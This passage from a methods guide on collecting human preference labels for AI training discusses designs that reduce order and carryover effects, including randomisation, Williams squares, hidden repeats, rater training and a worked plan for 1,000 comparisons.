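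## Which collection designs reduce these effects?

Planning for order effects before collecting answers requires fewer assumptions than correcting for them afterwards. But no single design removes every kind of carryover, and some designs reduce one kind while increasing another.

### Random order and balanced positions

The easiest precaution is to show each rater the items in a new random order. Errors caused by item order then differ between raters and mostly average out. Suppose raters score an item 4 points too high after a bad item and 4 points too low after a good one. If fifteen raters all see it after the same bad item, their average is 4 points too high. If each rater has a separate order, and the preceding item is equally likely to be good or bad, the average is typically off by about 1 point.

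Beck and colleagues recommend random order until researchers better understand what causes order effects. They also advise developers to document how they collected the labels. Shuffling is easy, but it can't remove an influence that is present in every order. If the pool contains many extreme items, they may shift every rater's standard. Tired raters may also use a label less often late in the session. If each rater gets a new random order, this fatigue affects all items about equally, so comparisons between items stay fair, but the overall rate of the label is still too low.

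Counterbalancing the positions of the responses does the same within a comparison. If two raters judge each pair, the software can randomize which response appears on the left for the first rater and swap the sides for the second. Randomizing separately for each rater would give both the same arrangement half the time. Swapping the sides costs nothing, and a developer who records the positions can later correct for the remaining shrinkage in the scores.

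### The Williams square

With a few items, a developer can choose a set of orders in which each item directly follows every other item equally often. Random orders achieve this balance only on average. Williams (1949), in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, described how to construct such a set for experiments that apply several treatments in turn to the same subject. The design is called a Williams square, and for four items it consists of four orders.

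| Rater | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Every column contains all four letters, so each item appears once in each position. The neighbouring pairs are AB, BD and DC in the first row, BC, CA and AD in the second, CD, DB and BA in the third, and DA, AC and CB in the fourth. There are 12 ways to put one of four items directly before another, and each occurs once.

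The square treats the letters as a circle in which A follows D. The first row moves forward one letter (A to B), then two (B to D), then three (D to C). Each later row shifts every letter in the row above forward by one. Because the three steps are all different, no letter directly follows the same letter twice. An even number of items needs as many orders as there are items, and an odd number needs twice as many.

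The square leaves several things unbalanced. A comes two places before B and two places before D, but never two places before C, so an influence that lasts for two items doesn't cancel out. A also follows D only when A is second, so the data for A alone can't separate the effect of following D from the effect of coming second.

In addition, no item ever follows itself. Suppose D is so bad that whatever comes next gains 0.6 points. A, B and C each follow D in one of the four orders, so they gain 0.15 points on average, while D gains nothing. This makes D look 0.15 points worse relative to the others than it is. *Change-over designs* (1970) describes correcting this by repeating the last item, so that the first order becomes A B D C C. Every item then follows every item once, including itself. This may work for doses of a drug, but a rater who immediately sees the same response again will probably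 just repeat the score.

The square also balances only the order of the items. If carryover depends on whether the rater accepted the previous item, the developer can't balance it in advance, because nobody knows what the rater will accept.

Li and Ding simulated how much a Williams square helps AI judges find the best of six items when their verdicts are averaged over 6, 12 or 18 orders. The square raised the chance of finding the best item by 1.2, 2.0 and 3.1 percentage points respectively over random orders for a judge modelled on Claude Haiku 4.5, which treated the first item in a batch differently from the rest. It made no detectable difference for a judge modelled on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose verdicts depended little on position. Li and Ding expect the advantage to shrink as the number of items grows, because the first position then matters less.

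A full square for 50 tweets needs 50 orders, so random order is usually more practical. The square suits smaller sets, such as four questions on a rating form or four blocks of items. With four questions, the developer needs only four versions of the form.

### Separating questions and hiding answers

The surest way to stop a question about tone from affecting answers about overall quality is to put the two questions to different raters. This removes order effects between them, but it takes more rater time because more people have to read each response. The text raters studied by Broukhim and colleagues took 79 seconds per comparison on average. Suppose reading takes 60 seconds and each question takes 10. One person can answer both questions in 80 seconds, while two people need a total of 140 seconds, or 75 percent more. With separate raters, the developer also can't see whether the people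 who dislike a response's tone are the ones who give it a low overall mark.

Randomizing the question order is cheaper but less thorough. On the first item, raters who haven't yet seen the second question can't be influenced by it when they answer the first. By the second item, they know both questions are coming and may think about tone from the start.

Showing each question on a separate screen is meant to reduce the influence that questions have on each other when they appear together. It may also make raters less likely to leave something out of one answer because they have already said it in another. But separate screens also changed how often raters called tweets offensive, and the data don't show which rate was right. This design also requires an extra click per question. A developer should keep one layout throughout a project, because mixing layouts would combine labels with different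 thresholds.

Hiding raters' earlier answers is meant to reduce copying and the wish to look consistent. The clearest evidence comes from a language model, Gemma, which changed its first answer more than twice as often when that answer was hidden. People may remember an answer that has left the screen, so the effect on them could be smaller. Broukhim and colleagues also hid the number on their rating slider to avoid anchoring, and a slider position is probably harder to remember and repeat than "73". However, raters who can't return to earlier answers can't fix slips. A reasonable compromise is to allow changes until the rater moves to the next item, and to keep a record of them.

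### Judging before seeing the AI's advice

When an AI suggests a label, the developer can ask for the rater's own judgment first, then show the suggestion and allow a change. This prevents the rater from copying the suggestion in the first answer. The second answer may be more accurate, because the suggestion can reveal something the rater missed, but the rater may also stick to the first answer to stay consistent. The developer should store both answers, because the first is a better measure of what people think without help, and comparing the two shows how far the suggestion moves them.

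Beck found that people corrected the AI's greenhouse gas figures less often when they had to type in the right figure after rejecting one. This is another reason to try having everyone enter a figure before seeing the AI's suggestion, since accepting the suggestion would then no longer save work.

This also gives up most of the time that suggestions are meant to save. A faster version collects independent judgments on only a random tenth of the items. If people accept a wrong suggestion far more often than they make the same mistake unaided, the suggestions are causing errors. In a long oversight session, independent judgments don't remove the influence of the person's own earlier approvals. Detecting that influence requires a comparison with fresh reviewers.

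### Shorter sessions and breaks

Short sessions are meant to reduce fatigue and any bias that lasts a whole session. The evidence that fatigue changes answers is modest. Beck and colleagues found that labels drifted by a few points over 50 tweets, while Broukhim and colleagues found no drift in scores over 20 comparisons. Raters who labeled the same number of tweets drifted about as much with 50 screens as with 100, so Beck and colleagues suggest that the number of items matters more than the number of screens. A break can also shift answers, as when one annotator's labels jumped between batches done on different days.

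The stronger argument for short sessions is that answers from the same session tend to share errors. But each new session also needs instructions, so very short ones waste money. If the instructions take *c* minutes, each comparison takes *t* minutes, and the correlation between answers in a session is ρ, the number of comparisons that gives the most information per paid minute is

n = √((c/t) × (1 − ρ)/ρ).

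If instructions take five minutes and each comparison takes 79 seconds, the best session length is about 6 comparisons when the correlation is 0.1 and about 19 when it is 0.01. Like the design effect, the formula applies to an overall average. It also ignores any benefit of practice. A developer who doesn't know the correlation could start with about ten comparisons per session and estimate the correlation from the results.

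### Ratings in place of choices

Continuous ratings make order effects easier to measure and remove, though they don't prevent them. Broukhim and colleagues point out that a binary choice discards the strength of a preference. Suppose response A is 2 points better than B, and whichever response comes second gains 2.6 points. A then scores 4.6 points higher than B when it comes second and 0.6 points lower when it comes first. Averaging these differences recovers the true gap of 2 points. With binary choices, A would win once and lose once, so the pair would look tied.

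Slider scores can move slightly towards the previous score, and a handle that starts in the middle can produce many accidental scores of 50, so it is safer to show no handle until the rater clicks. People also use scales differently. In the experiment by Broukhim and colleagues, the reliability of one rater's scores for text was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect, and averaging the scores of about nine raters raised it to 0.74. Raters may disagree largely because some give higher scores in general, which matters less when a developer uses the difference between one rater's two scores.

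Annotators can record which response they prefer, and how strongly, on a single slider that runs from "A much better" to "B much better". They don't score each response first, so they have no earlier scores to match when they choose.

### Hidden repeats

The designs described so far try to reduce carryover. Hidden repeats measure how much answers change by showing some items again without telling the rater which ones. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating items across sessions to find answers with no stable opinion behind them, and asking for the same judgment in different words to find opinions that depend on the wording.

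The two annotators in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* each labelled 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" as annoying, legitimate or unsure. In each of two batches, the software repeated 40 of an annotator's early items later on, under new identification numbers. One annotator gave the same label to 61 of the 80 repeated items, and the other to 67. Most of the changes were between "legitimate" and "unsure". The researchers excluded the repeats when they calculated how often each annotator found the phrase annoying.

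The first annotator's self-agreement was 76 percent, only slightly higher than the 74 percent agreement between the two annotators. Both called most items legitimate, so their labels would often have matched even if neither had a stable opinion about the doubtful cases. A developer should therefore report agreement on the rare label separately, or compare the overall rate with the agreement expected by chance from the mix of labels.

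The repeats also came in the same batch as the originals, so they could not be used to measure the jump between batches. Measuring change between days requires some repeats in a later session. A longer gap also gives people time to forget, which matters more for AI responses than for short phrases because a striking response is easy to recognise. The 80 repeats added 8 percent to each annotator's work. With only 80, the margin of error on either self-agreement rate is about 8 or 9 percentage points.

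### Paying raters to agree with themselves

Paying raters a bonus for high self-agreement, or removing those with low self-agreement, creates consistency pressure if raters know or guess that it happens. They then have a reason to remember their earlier answers, write them down, or follow a simple rule such as always choosing the longer response. Any of these raises self-agreement without making the answers a better guide to what the rater prefers, so the repeated items no longer give an independent measure of stability.

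Such a screen would also remove careful people by chance, while a rater who always picks the longer response would pass every time. Suppose a project gives each rater ten repeats and keeps those who match on at least eight. Someone who keeps 76 percent of their labels on average, like the first annotator, would fail 44 percent of the time, and someone who keeps 84 percent, like the second, would fail 21 percent of the time.

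A better way to screen raters is to use a question whose answer doesn't depend on taste. Broukhim and colleagues included a comparison between a coherent response and an obviously nonsensical one, and excluded the 12 of 106 people who preferred the nonsense. This catches people who aren't reading, but not those who read carelessly. Repeated items are more useful for judging the dataset than for judging the rater. The developer can tell raters that some items will recur, that they are free to change their minds, and that their pay doesn't depend on matching their earlier answers.

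### Training people to fit the model

Another approach is to change how people answer so that their answers fit the formula used for training. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a simple delivery game. A vehicle lost 1 point for each move, gained 1 for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its goal. Participants learned these rules and then compared pairs of short drives.

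The researchers considered two main rules that people might use to choose between drives. Under the partial return rule, people prefer the drive that earned more points, and under the regret rule, they prefer the one whose decisions were closer to the best possible ones. Suppose the vehicle makes three moves away from the goal and collects a coin in one drive, and makes three moves straight towards the goal in another. The first drive scores −2 and the second −3, so people using partial return would prefer the first. People using regret would prefer the second if heading for the goal was the better plan. An algorithm that assumes the wrong rule will misinterpret the answers.

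In the first experiment, about 40 participants saw each drive's partial return on the screen, about 40 saw its regret, and about 40 saw neither. Seeing either number moved people's choices towards the matching rule. Showing these numbers isn't practical in ordinary data collection, because calculating them requires knowing the values that the developer wants to learn.

The second experiment taught people to use one of the rules, with ten people in each group. Training in either rule affected people's choices in the game where they learned it, but only partial return training still had a significant effect in a new game with a spaceship. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret tired people out, and participants trained in the regret rule did report more trouble focusing. Untrained participants' choices were also already close to the regret rule, so training in that rule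 had less room to change people's answers.

The third experiment changed only the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers slightly but significantly towards partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random events, a question designed to move answers towards a third rule didn't significantly do so, but it significantly moved them towards regret. So a plausible change of wording can have an effect that the developer didn't intend.

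These last two experiments had only nine or ten people per group. The significance tests compared individual judgments, although each person made dozens of them, so the evidence is weaker than the tests suggest.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they changed how people expressed their values without changing the values themselves. This claim is easier to defend in the game, where the researchers had told everyone what each event was worth, than when raters compare two replies to someone whose mother has died, where no such values are given. Training raters to count factual claims in those replies might make their ratings more consistent by teaching them to ignore kindness.

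Such training helps when the original question was ambiguous and the developer has a good reason to want one meaning. For example, winning the lottery is better than losing, but buying the ticket may still be a bad decision. Asking "Which outcome was better?" or "Which decision was better?" helps people answer the intended question. Training distorts people's answers when it teaches them to leave out something they care about because the formula has no place for it. Telling raters never to contradict an earlier choice would make their answers fit a single set of scores more closely, but some of the agreement would come from the instruction.

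A better fit doesn't show which of these has happened. In the second experiment, training people to use partial return made their answers fit that rule better, but the reward functions learned from their answers produced good driving less often than those learned from untrained people's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a technical difficulty in recovering rewards with the partial return rule. A developer could run a similar check by training one system on each set of answers and asking people who received no special training which system behaves better.

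### Reasons to keep some context

Removing all context would also remove information that helps people judge well. If two medical answers recommend different doses, a rater who sees both knows that something needs checking, while a rater who sees only one may accept it. Li and Ding note that grant panels usually judge proposals together, so each proposal is measured against the others. This makes sense when there is money for only five proposals, but less sense when the panel has to decide whether each one meets a fixed safety requirement.

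Splitting related items between raters has a similar drawback, because raters can't compare their own answers across those items. A person who sees jokes about two rival parties can notice that they are treating the parties differently and correct it. If the developer wants equal treatment, that person's answer to the second joke may be the better one. Giving the jokes to different people shows how they react to each joke alone, which helps to find favouritism but not to remove it.

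Some projects also need raters to apply a stable standard. Moderators who enforce a written policy should treat similar posts alike, even if their personal reactions vary from day to day. The developer can give everyone the same policy and the same few reference examples at the start of each session, so that raters can compare their answers with these instead of with their own previous answers. However, the examples influence everyone in the same direction, so a badly chosen set leads raters to make the same error. Giving two groups of raters different sets would show how much the choice matters, but the developer would have to prepare a second set.

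### A plan for 1,000 comparisons

Suppose a developer can pay for 1,000 comparisons of text responses and wants both training data and some information about carryover. The developer could hire 50 raters for 20 comparisons each, in two sessions of ten on different days. Each rater would work for about 35 minutes, assuming 79 seconds per comparison, five minutes of instructions, a two-minute reminder on the second day and one nonsense check. At $12 an hour, the rate Broukhim and colleagues paid, this would cost about $350 before platform fees. If about 11 percent fail the nonsense check, as in their study, the developer would need to recruit about 57 people, plus a few more to replace those who don't return.

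Raters give one answer per comparison, on a slider from "A much better" to "B much better". They can't see their earlier answers, and their pay doesn't depend on agreeing with them. The table shows how the 1,000 comparisons are divided.

| Part | Per rater | Total | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons | 10 | 500 | 250 pairs, each judged by two raters with the sides reversed |
| Lead-in comparisons | 4 | 200 | 100 pairs, half differing mainly in tone and half in accuracy |
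| Target comparisons | 4 | 200 | 20 pairs, each judged by ten raters |
| Hidden repeats | 2 | 100 | Ordinary comparisons from the first session, shown again in the second |

The lead-in and target comparisons form a small randomised test. Each target offers a polite but slightly vague response and a blunt but precise one. Five of its ten raters see it directly after a lead-in about tone, and the other five see it directly after a lead-in about accuracy. Every rater judges two targets after each kind of lead-in, so a general taste for politeness affects both conditions equally. The remaining comparisons come in a fresh random order. The lead-ins and targets are real comparisons, so the developer can also use them for training.

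If tone stays on raters' minds, they should choose the polite response more often after a lead-in about tone than after one about accuracy. With 100 targets after each type of lead-in, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points. If raters chose the polite response 58 percent of the time after tone and 46 percent after accuracy, the 12-point difference could be due to chance, but the true effect could also be as large as 26 points. A test of this size can reliably detect an effect of about 20 points, similar to the one that followed a run of hateful tweets. Reliably detecting a 5-point effect would take more than 6,000 comparisons, including lead-ins, and cost over $1,600 even without instructions.

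The rest of the data allows a more sensitive test of a simpler kind of carryover. Because the software randomly chooses which side each response appears on, raters should pick the same side as last time in about half of the cases. With 900 consecutive pairs of answers, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. A much higher rate would suggest that raters tend to repeat their last side or strongly favor one side, while a much lower rate would suggest that they tend to switch.

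The software should reverse the sides in half of the hidden repeats. If raters agree with themselves much less often on the reversed ones, position is probably affecting their answers. Fifty repeats of each kind would reveal only a large difference.

All of these checks depend on what the developer records for each comparison.

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Anonymous rater code, session and starting time | Separates differences between people from differences between days |
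| Place in the session | Shows fatigue or practice |
| Which response was on the left | Measures the position effect |
| The previous item and the answer to it | Measures carryover |
| Time taken and any changes before submitting | Helps identify hurried answers |
| Exact wording and layout of the form | Allows others to repeat the study |
| Skipped, failed and deleted comparisons | Preserves the true order of items |

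Before collecting the data, the developer should decide what each result would change. For example, if the test shows that tone lead-ins clearly favour polite responses, the next round could balance what comes before every close call between tone and accuracy. If the result is unclear, the developer could keep the random order and repeat the test in the next round, because combining four rounds would cut the margin of error from 14 points to 7.
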